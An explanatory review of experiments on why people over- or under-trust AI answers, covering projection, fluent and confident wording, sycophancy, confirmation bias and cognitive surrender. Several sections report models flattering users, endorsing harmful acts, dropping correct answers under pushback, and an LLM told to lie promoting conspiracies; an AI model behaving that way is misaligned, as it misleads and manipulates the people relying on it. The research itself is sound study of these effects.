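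The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real conversations with the chatbot Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers came from misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have had. The other half saw stranger misunderstandings, which other parents had rated equally useless. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the stranger errors, and the accuracy they expected from the chatbot fell 80% more. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

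Within three weeks, only 1.3% of the parents who had seen strange errors (about 6 people) asked Dewey a question, compared with 3.3% of the rest (about 15 people). Because these numbers are so small, this result is much less firm than those for trust and for the choice of link. Parents generally rated Dewey's answers as very useful, so those put off by a strange error probably lost a good source of advice. Strange errors are also easier to notice than plausible ones, so a well-informed user might even prefer them.

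A user who gives up on an AI may not find out when it improves. In Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), cautious users don't try an AI on tasks they consider unsafe, so improvements on those tasks never change their beliefs. Progress on tasks they already use it for can still encourage them to try similar ones. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, users who project adopt an improving AI too late, then use it even for tasks that people do better.

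A newer experiment casts doubt on how much failures on easy tasks put people off using AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

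Participants bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their ratings of how well they expected AI to perform for them did fall more after failures on simple diagrams. Projection may therefore have affected what they believed without much changing what they would pay. Participants also saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which gave them less reason to infer its ability from the particular diagrams it got wrong.

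People who rarely read or watched anything about AI were an exception. After seeing five failures on simple diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than other participants who had seen the same failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that these people had weaker expectations of how AI performs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

Participants' bids for a chance to use the tool depended more on how many failures they had seen than on what kind, but the number affected bids less than it should have. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten. Participants bid an average of 27 cents and 21 cents, so they undervalued the more reliable tool by 18 cents. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves, though, and may have bid less because they doubted their own wording.

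### Expecting AI to choose as people would

People project their own preferences onto AI, as well as their own sense of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much of a sum to bet or give to a stranger. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

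Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, people gave away 27 on average and predicted the AI would give 32. GPT-4o gave 49. In one bet, people staked 32 of 100 tokens and predicted the AI would stake 36, but GPT-4o staked only 12. The researchers scored each average prediction from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched the AI's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

Participants also expected the AI to choose as they had. For every ten extra tokens participants gave away, they predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. To test whether they were simply repeating their earlier answers, the researchers included a sharing problem in which participants had made no choice of their own. Generous participants again predicted a generous AI. The tendency was about as strong in a second group, who predicted other people's choices. People who used AI more often did not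 predict its choices more accurately.

Such a user may let an AI decide things that he should decide himself, and a better AI can then make him worse off. Suppose a man is choosing how much to donate to a charity, and his own guess would be off by $10 from the amount that suits him best. An AI would be off by $21, but he notices only half of its bias and thinks it would be off by $10.50, so he relies on his own guess. A new version would be off by $19, which he thinks is $9.50, so he lets it decide and ends up off by $19 instead of $10.

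### When projection is reasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may not be a bias. A new user knows a lot about people and very little about the AI, so how hard a task is for people is a natural first guess at how hard it is for the AI. Learning about each task separately would avoid the errors of projection, but she would need far more experience before she could use the AI well.

The guess is more accurate for some tasks than others. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that people and AI respond similarly to dilemmas in content moderation, which means deciding which posts a website should remove. If AI also tends to make mistakes on the cases that people find hard, a moderator who assumes that AI struggles where people do will know roughly which decisions to check.

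Except for the one by Anthis and colleagues, which used staged errors, the experiments on projection tested people's expectations against models from 2024 or earlier. But a task's difficulty for people is still an unreliable guide to whether current models can do it. Kelly and colleagues note in *Humanity's First Exam* that leading models can still fail at tasks people consider simple or routine.

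But as models improve, the same habit can lead to different errors. The participants who predicted ChatGPT's maths results expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. If people expected the same of a model that solved 98% of both, they would underestimate it by 8 percentage points on the easiest and 33 on the hardest. They could still overestimate the same model's ability to count the mugs in a photograph.

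## Why do fluent, confident and agreeable answers seem more reliable?

Fluent, confident and agreeable answers seem more reliable because people have learned to judge one another by these signs. Someone who can't check an answer, and can't tell from the task whether an AI will get it right, can still judge the answer by its wording. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

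A sign is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds of being right, given the sign = odds before × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a woman asks an online forum why her tomatoes are splitting, and half the replies are right. If 80% of the right replies are well written but only 40% of the wrong ones are, a well-written reply has a two-in-three chance of being right. If she instead asks a chatbot whose right and wrong answers are both well written 99% of the time, good writing doesn't help her judge whether an answer is right.

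### Fluency

People usually need some understanding of a subject to write clearly about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Descartes thought using words appropriately in all kinds of situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Alan Turing later proposed testing machines by whether an interrogator could tell their typed answers from a person's. LLMs weaken the link between language and understanding because they write fluently on almost any subject, including those they get wrong.

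In their review, Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to perceive a mind behind language that resembles human language, even when the language is poor evidence of one. They compare this to seeing faces in clouds. Knowing that the writer is a computer may not prevent it. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, read understanding into its replies. Freire and colleagues conclude that such impressions can be stronger than the evidence for them, not that they are always mistaken.

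Well-written answers can be false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the LLM to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also rated the LLM as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

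The two groups read different arguments, so the experiment doesn't isolate fluency. The false case may have been more interesting. The danger also depends on how developers and operators set up the model. Instructing the LLM to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

People may also react less harshly to mistakes when a chatbot seems human. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an online customer service experiment in which a chatbot's false statements hurt satisfaction less when people perceived the chatbot as more human. But people can be satisfied with a chatbot and still doubt what it told them. Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing belief when they found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer.

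### Conversational manner

A person who responds to the specifics of a question has usually listened and thought about it. A chatbot can respond to the specifics of any question, whether or not it has the facts. This makes its answers seem tailored to the user, as the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar notes in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

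Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatty manner makes misinformation more believable. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received a false answer in a more or less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got the chattier version found the information more credible.

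Many people assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. According to Liao and Sundar, a conversational reply makes this assumption less likely to come to mind, so people trust the answer more.

Every participant received misinformation, so the experiment can't show whether the chatty style made people worse at telling true from false. The style may have raised belief in all answers equally, which would help users when the answers were correct.

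The experiment also compared ways of prompting people to check answers. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

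People who chose to check may already have been more suspicious, so the required check is better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. *The Decision to Verify* reports that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do. It also found that a warm style made people agree more with wrong answers, so some of the people who most need to check may not use an optional button.

### Confidence

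Confidence is a useful sign of reliability in people partly because they lose credibility when they are sure of something and wrong. A mechanic who confidently misdiagnoses a gearbox will find his customers harder to convince next time. Users may never discover a chatbot's mistake, and the model's confidence may not match its accuracy.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found them overconfident by nine points on average. That figure partly reflects the choice of tests. In one test, for example, the models had to judge ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. On easier tests of science and reading, most models were underconfident.

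Another test asked models to guess how long a person would live, given their sex and current age, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the real chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, models put their chance of success at 34% on average, but the true figure was 10%. Across all versions of the test, six chat models averaged 67% confidence and 53% accuracy. Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged about 54% on both. LLMs are therefore not inevitably overconfident, although the test covers only one kind of question.

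These models gave their confidence as a number because the researchers asked for one, whereas ordinary answers express it in words, if at all. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied this wording in five languages. They had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each language, with a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in every answer, and then checked how often the strongly worded answers were wrong.

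To test how people respond to the wording, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages other than English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The table compares their choices with the error rates of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smallest model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

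| Language | People relied on strongly worded answers | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Llama-3.1-8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a wrong but strongly worded answer by multiplying people's reliance by the model's error rate. The estimate is about 7% for GPT-4o in English and 55% for the small Llama model in Japanese. These figures are rough because the calculation combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions.

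Relying heavily on strongly worded answers was sometimes reasonable. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so someone who relied on only two thirds of them might even have been too cautious if looking things up took effort. But relying on 79% of such answers would be a serious mistake with a model that got 70% of them wrong, and participants could not tell from the wording whether a model was usually right or usually wrong.

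People relied less on an answer when it sounded unsure. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, and most of its Japanese phrases expressed uncertainty, but bilingual speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on emphatic ones. Removing words such as "definitely" would therefore do little to make readers more careful.

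Training may encourage models to sound sure. Developers commonly have people choose the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on that model. If people prefer certainty, the chatbot learns to express it. Rathi and colleagues cite this as one of two explanations that earlier research has proposed for overconfident wording. The other is that models learn from online forums, where questions often sound confident and answers often contain hedges.

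Suppose a woman compares a confident and a hedged version of the same answer, and picks the confident one unless she notices a mistake. If she notices only one mistake in four, she picks the confident version three times out of four even when the answer is wrong. A chatbot trained on her choices would do best to sound confident every time. If she noticed three mistakes in four, it would do better to hedge whenever an answer had more than a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Better checking by raters could therefore make a chatbot's wording a better guide to whether its answers are right, but the chatbot would still sound confident about many answers that were more likely wrong than right.

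### Agreement

When two people reach the same conclusion separately, each has good reason to be more confident in it. Suppose a man is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and an AI that doesn't know his answer is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that he is right rises to 90%. If they disagree, it falls to 37%, and he should switch to the AI's answer.

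Sycophancy breaks this independence. Suppose the AI sees his answer first and half the time endorses it whether or not it is right. Its agreement now raises the chance that he is right to only 78%. If he still treats it as an independent opinion, he will be 12 points too confident. Its disagreement is as informative as before, because it never disagrees to please him. A user who suspects flattery should therefore give the AI's agreement less weight but still take its objections seriously.

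The best-known experiments on sycophancy concern personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. Most replies took no clear side and were excluded from that figure, so the models endorsed a much smaller share of the harmful acts overall.

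The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models had to choose between two verdicts, and they sided with the writer in 51% of the posts. Random choices would have sided with the writer about half the time, so this result alone can't separate flattery from poor judgment. The results for general advice are better evidence that models lean towards the user.

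Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to see how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or found them at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns.

| Compared with people who got the critical reply | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
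|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

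These differences don't show how much harm flattery does by itself, because the experiments had no neutral AI. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of the AI in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the accusing AI made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Some participants may have had little to apologise for, since the live conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison was difficult because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

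Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants considered the sycophantic and critical versions of an AI equally objective, perhaps because models rarely write explicitly that the user is right. When a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model credited him with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

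People were also swayed by an adviser they thought less of. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the adviser less and rated the reply lower in quality, but it affected their judgment of the quarrel about as much. Making the AI's tone warm or machine-like also had no detectable effect on that judgment, unlike the chatty style in the health experiment.

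*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included the middle condition that these experiments lacked. It used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept disputing their answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

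Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Since the ordinary version was already quite agreeable, people may notice a lack of approval more than extra praise.

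The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, and people changed their policy opinions about equally often. Those who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions. With about 50 people per version in each study, smaller differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The accuracy scores also come from the factual questions, not the participants' own conversations, so people did not necessarily reject better answers. They may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed.

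### Confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it more weight. This confirmation bias can start with the question they ask. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that people looking into caffeine tend to search for its "risks" or its "benefits", depending on which they have in mind, instead of its effects. A chatbot that goes along with the question then gives them one side of the evidence.

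But Batista and Griffiths show that even someone without this bias can go wrong. Suppose a man sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. He thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "even numbers" are equally likely, and asks a chatbot for another example. Only one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two, so if the chatbot picks examples at random, one that fits the narrow rule is ten times as likely when that rule is true. He is 91% sure of the narrow rule after seeing 8, 10, 12, and 99% sure after a second such example.

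His reasoning is sound if the chatbot picked the examples at random. If the true rule were "even numbers", the first random example would have ruled out his guess nine times in ten. But if the chatbot picked examples to fit his guess, he would have seen the same kind of example under either rule, so he has learned nothing about which rule is right.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule, "even numbers", from examples an AI gave them. Of those who received random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the AI chose examples to fit their guess and 5.9% with GPT-5.1 under ordinary instructions. The ordinary model also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did. Every example the AI gave obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people without praising them or stating anything false.

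Confirmation bias is harder to distinguish from reasonable trust when an AI gives a direct opinion. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed symptoms with an AI's help, and their choices and confidence depended on whether the AI agreed with them. The paper accepts that deference to the AI could explain why people changed their answers, but argues that the results as a whole also point to confirmation bias. However, someone who is right 70% of the time should also feel surer when an independent AI agrees. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to show that people gain more confidence from agreement, or lose less from disagreement, than the AI's accuracy justifies.

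### Are these cues reasonable shortcuts?

When a user compares two models, it may be sensible to trust the one that writes better, because more capable models also tend to write better. If an old chatbot gives her a muddled paragraph and a new one gives her a clear explanation, the new one is probably more accurate. But most of the time she is using one chatbot and wants to know which of its answers to doubt. The quality of the writing can't help her with that if the chatbot writes equally well when it is wrong.

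The case for trusting these cues is strongest for confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, answers were much more likely to be right when models gave them higher confidence percentages. Confident wording was less informative. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but wording made no significant difference for the two Llama models that Rathi and colleagues tested. Agreeableness can even be a sign of lower reliability, since the more agreeable versions of GPT-5.4-mini abandoned more correct answers under pressure.

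Two measurements would show whether readers give a particular cue too much weight. Researchers would first collect right and wrong answers from one model on one subject and count how often the cue appears in each group. They would then reword the same answers, both right and wrong, to add or remove the cue, and ask readers how likely each answer is to be correct. Suppose fluent wording is 1.2 times as common among the model's right answers as among its wrong ones. A reader who would otherwise be 70% sure should then be about 74% sure of a fluent answer. If readers are 85% sure of fluent answers on average, they are giving fluency too much weight, even though it is a sign of accuracy.

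## Why do people accept wrong AI answers and feel surer afterwards?

People accept wrong AI answers partly because a ready-made answer leaves them little reason to keep thinking. They may then feel surer because a clear answer is easy to read, and they tend to mistake that ease for knowledge. In recent experiments, participants who asked an AI for answers followed most of the wrong ones, and their confidence rose even when the AI was wrong half the time or more. But in the most striking of these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the AI give wrong answers. It is also often sensible in ordinary life to accept an answer without checking it.

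### How a ready answer replaces one's own

Suppose a woman wants to know how much paint to buy for her hallway. If she measured the walls and worked out their area, she would arrive at six litres. Instead she asks a chatbot, and it tells her ten. Even if that seems a lot, she may only lower it to eight or nine because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a given number when adjusting it.

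She also stops looking for other answers. Without an answer, she would have to fetch a tape measure, and might then notice that three doors and a window take up much of the wall. Now she will measure only if she first decides that the chatbot needs checking. A chatbot also usually gives one answer. A web search might have turned up sources that disagreed and made her pause, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

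Then she reads the chatbot's explanation, follows each step and feels that she knows how to estimate paint. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites older research in which people were overconfident about material that felt fluent, and argues that students mistake this feeling of fluency for understanding. Difficulty normally prompts people to check their work. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken that prompt, especially for beginners.

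She may also pick up some of the chatbot's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who worked with a very confident AI remained more confident after the AI was gone.

All this happens more easily when the person has not yet formed an opinion. In most experiments on advice, people give their own answer first and then move only a third to a half of the way towards the adviser's. The woman never worked out that she needed six litres, so she has no estimate of her own to defend. Not having an estimate may be one reason people follow chatbots more closely than the older research suggests. The experiments below show how much people's answers and confidence change, but they don't separate the effects of anchoring, reduced search and the feeling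 of ease.

### Delegation and surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. Someone who offloads hands a particular task to a tool but keeps reasoning about the problem, while someone who surrenders adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

For example, a man choosing between two mortgages offloads only the arithmetic if he has an AI calculate the monthly payments, then weighs them himself against his plan to move in three years. If he instead asks the AI which mortgage to take and signs for the one it recommends, he has surrendered the decision, even if it was the better choice.

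Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, or System 1, and slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In their theory, a person who offloads work to an AI still uses System 2, while a person who surrenders lets the AI's answer replace it. Their experiments test whether people's answers get better and worse along with the AI's, which doesn't depend on whether an AI belongs in a list of human thinking systems.

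Surrender and offloading are hard to tell apart by watching what people do. When someone consulted an AI that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted the case as surrender if the person gave the AI's answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. By this count, 73% of the cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one.

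This count doesn't distinguish people who copied the answer in two seconds from people who studied the explanation and found it convincing. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own, and leaves out anyone who copied a right answer without thinking. The 73% is therefore better evidence of how often people follow wrong answers than of how often they stop thinking.

### An AI that is wrong half the time

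Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a jacket and a tie cost $110 together, and the jacket costs $100 more than the tie. The tie costs $5, but many people first think it costs $10.

Participants with access to the AI could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in the first experiment and in the third, which tested the effect of bonuses and feedback.

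| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. These averages cover all puzzles, but people with access opened the chat on only a little over half of them. If the AI affected answers only when people opened the chat, opening it raised accuracy by about 46 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 27 when it was wrong.

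People who opened the chat followed 93% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people often think of anyway. Participants without the AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of its influence.

Participants with the AI rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong AI answers increased. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because when the AI was wrong on half the puzzles, people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for the others. But they were about 26 points too confident, compared with about 19 points for people working alone, so a little over half of the rise in confidence was unjustified.

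In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71% when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong. A good AI could therefore more than make up for the lack of time, but people who chose to use it often may have differed from the others in other ways.

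The third experiment had 450 participants. Some received 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without the bonus and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

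But people with the bonus and feedback also did much better on the one puzzle everyone solved without the AI. Compared with that puzzle, they scored about 19 points lower when the AI was wrong, while the other group scored about 12 points lower. This difference may be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. Still, the results don't show that the bonus and feedback made wrong answers less harmful. They may have helped mostly by making people try harder on every puzzle. It is also unclear which of the two made the difference, because the same people received both.

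In the third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. They were more likely to be right when they were surer, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether a particular AI answer was wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. If the average person follows 80% of wrong answers, the more trusting person would follow about 93%. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, solved more of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, but they may simply have been better at the puzzles. In the second experiment, trust again predicted whether people followed the AI, but intelligence scores and enjoyment of effortful thinking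 did not.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Unlike Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people admitted that they didn't know an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let people decline to answer any of them.

The researchers wanted an AI that would give bad advice, so they used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people could query it live, and the share of "I don't know" responses (including blanks) fell from 36% without the AI to 6% with it. The model sometimes failed to reply, so in the next experiment, Study 1b, people who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers it had given earlier. This time the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%.

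Study 2 added confidence ratings and payment. Half of the 812 participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 55% | 89% | 46% | 81% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

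Among people who were not paid, right answers fell from 28% to 10% with the AI, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

The rise in confidence is also too large to be a side effect of fewer "I don't know" responses. Even if everyone who gave that response without the AI rated their confidence at zero, the average confidence in the other answers given without the AI would be only 36. Even without the AI, people said "I don't know" less often in Study 2 than in Study 1b, perhaps because asking them how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

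Marcoccia and colleagues describe these as effects of merely having access to AI. But unpaid participants in Study 2 requested the AI's answer on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so most of the effect probably came from reading the answers. Study 4 showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% among unpaid participants.

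The researchers expected paying people for accuracy to make them say "I don't know" more often, but less so when they had the AI. In Study 2, payment did not significantly raise the share of "I don't know" responses, with or without the AI. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the payment rule before every question, and payment raised that share from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. People with the AI also asked it for help less often and gave more right answers, but they still did much worse than people without it.

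Under this payment rule, a person should answer when she thinks she is more likely right than wrong, so someone who is 74% sure should answer. People with the AI made choices that fitted their beliefs, but their beliefs were badly wrong. At the average rates in Study 2, a paid participant would lose about 38 cents over six questions with the AI, 8 cents without it, and nothing by declining all six.

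Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's behaviour can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because this tool was usually wrong. But participants did not know that. They did not see the model's name, nobody told them which answers were right, and many of them may have used chatbots that do well on film questions.

Other models answered most of these questions correctly. In July 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same six. All three got the hardest one wrong, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each got five of the six right by the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so a person who was 76% confident in those answers would have been slightly too cautious. The experiments show how people treat an answer when they have no way to tell that its source is unusually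 bad.

### Overestimating one's own score

People who solve problems with an AI may also misjudge how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024; published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested this with 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance exam.

In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each problem. They got 13.0 right on average, about 3.5 more than an earlier sample who had worked alone, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.7, so people did slightly worse than if they had copied its answers.

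By their own descriptions, 59% of participants relied heavily on the AI, often pasting in the problem and accepting the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that such users "blindly trusted the system". But their scores were no worse than average, so the main problem was that they did not realise how many answers were wrong.

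It is less clear that the AI caused people to overrate themselves. The second study, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. On average, people with the AI got 13.3 right and estimated 17.1, while people without it got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four points, because the AI improved people's scores by about as much as it raised their estimates.

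Using the AI didn't make people much better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.62 with the AI and 0.61 without it, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the AI, they were on average 86% confident in their right answers and 83% confident in their wrong ones.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher also overestimated their scores more, but the link was weak. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so differences in self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. These people did not score better than the rest. The studies can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, although Welsch told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants rated their own understanding, and someone who overestimates their exam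 score may also overestimate their understanding of AI.

Other research also suggests that AI does not always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and all five groups guessed too low. The average underestimate was 0.5 questions for people who had used an AI without special feedback or reward and 0.9 for people without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

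The effect may also depend on the kind of help the AI gives. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people different kinds of help with diagnostic decisions. People became overconfident when the AI supported only their judgment, but underconfident when it supported both their memory and their judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who had no help.

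### When accepting the answer is sensible

Shaw and Nave write that surrendering to an AI can be reasonable, or even the best choice, when the AI is more accurate than the person. If people use the AI as they did in their first experiment, access to it raises their average score as long as it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. Even an AI that was wrong half the time helped, because people working alone were wrong slightly more often.

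Whether to check a particular answer is a separate decision. Checking takes time, so it is worthwhile only if:

chance the answer is wrong × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a man asks an AI which replacement pump fits his washing machine. A wrong pump will cost him $200, because the shop doesn't take returns. He could spend a few minutes checking the manual, time he values at $4, and he'd have a 60% chance of noticing if the AI is wrong.

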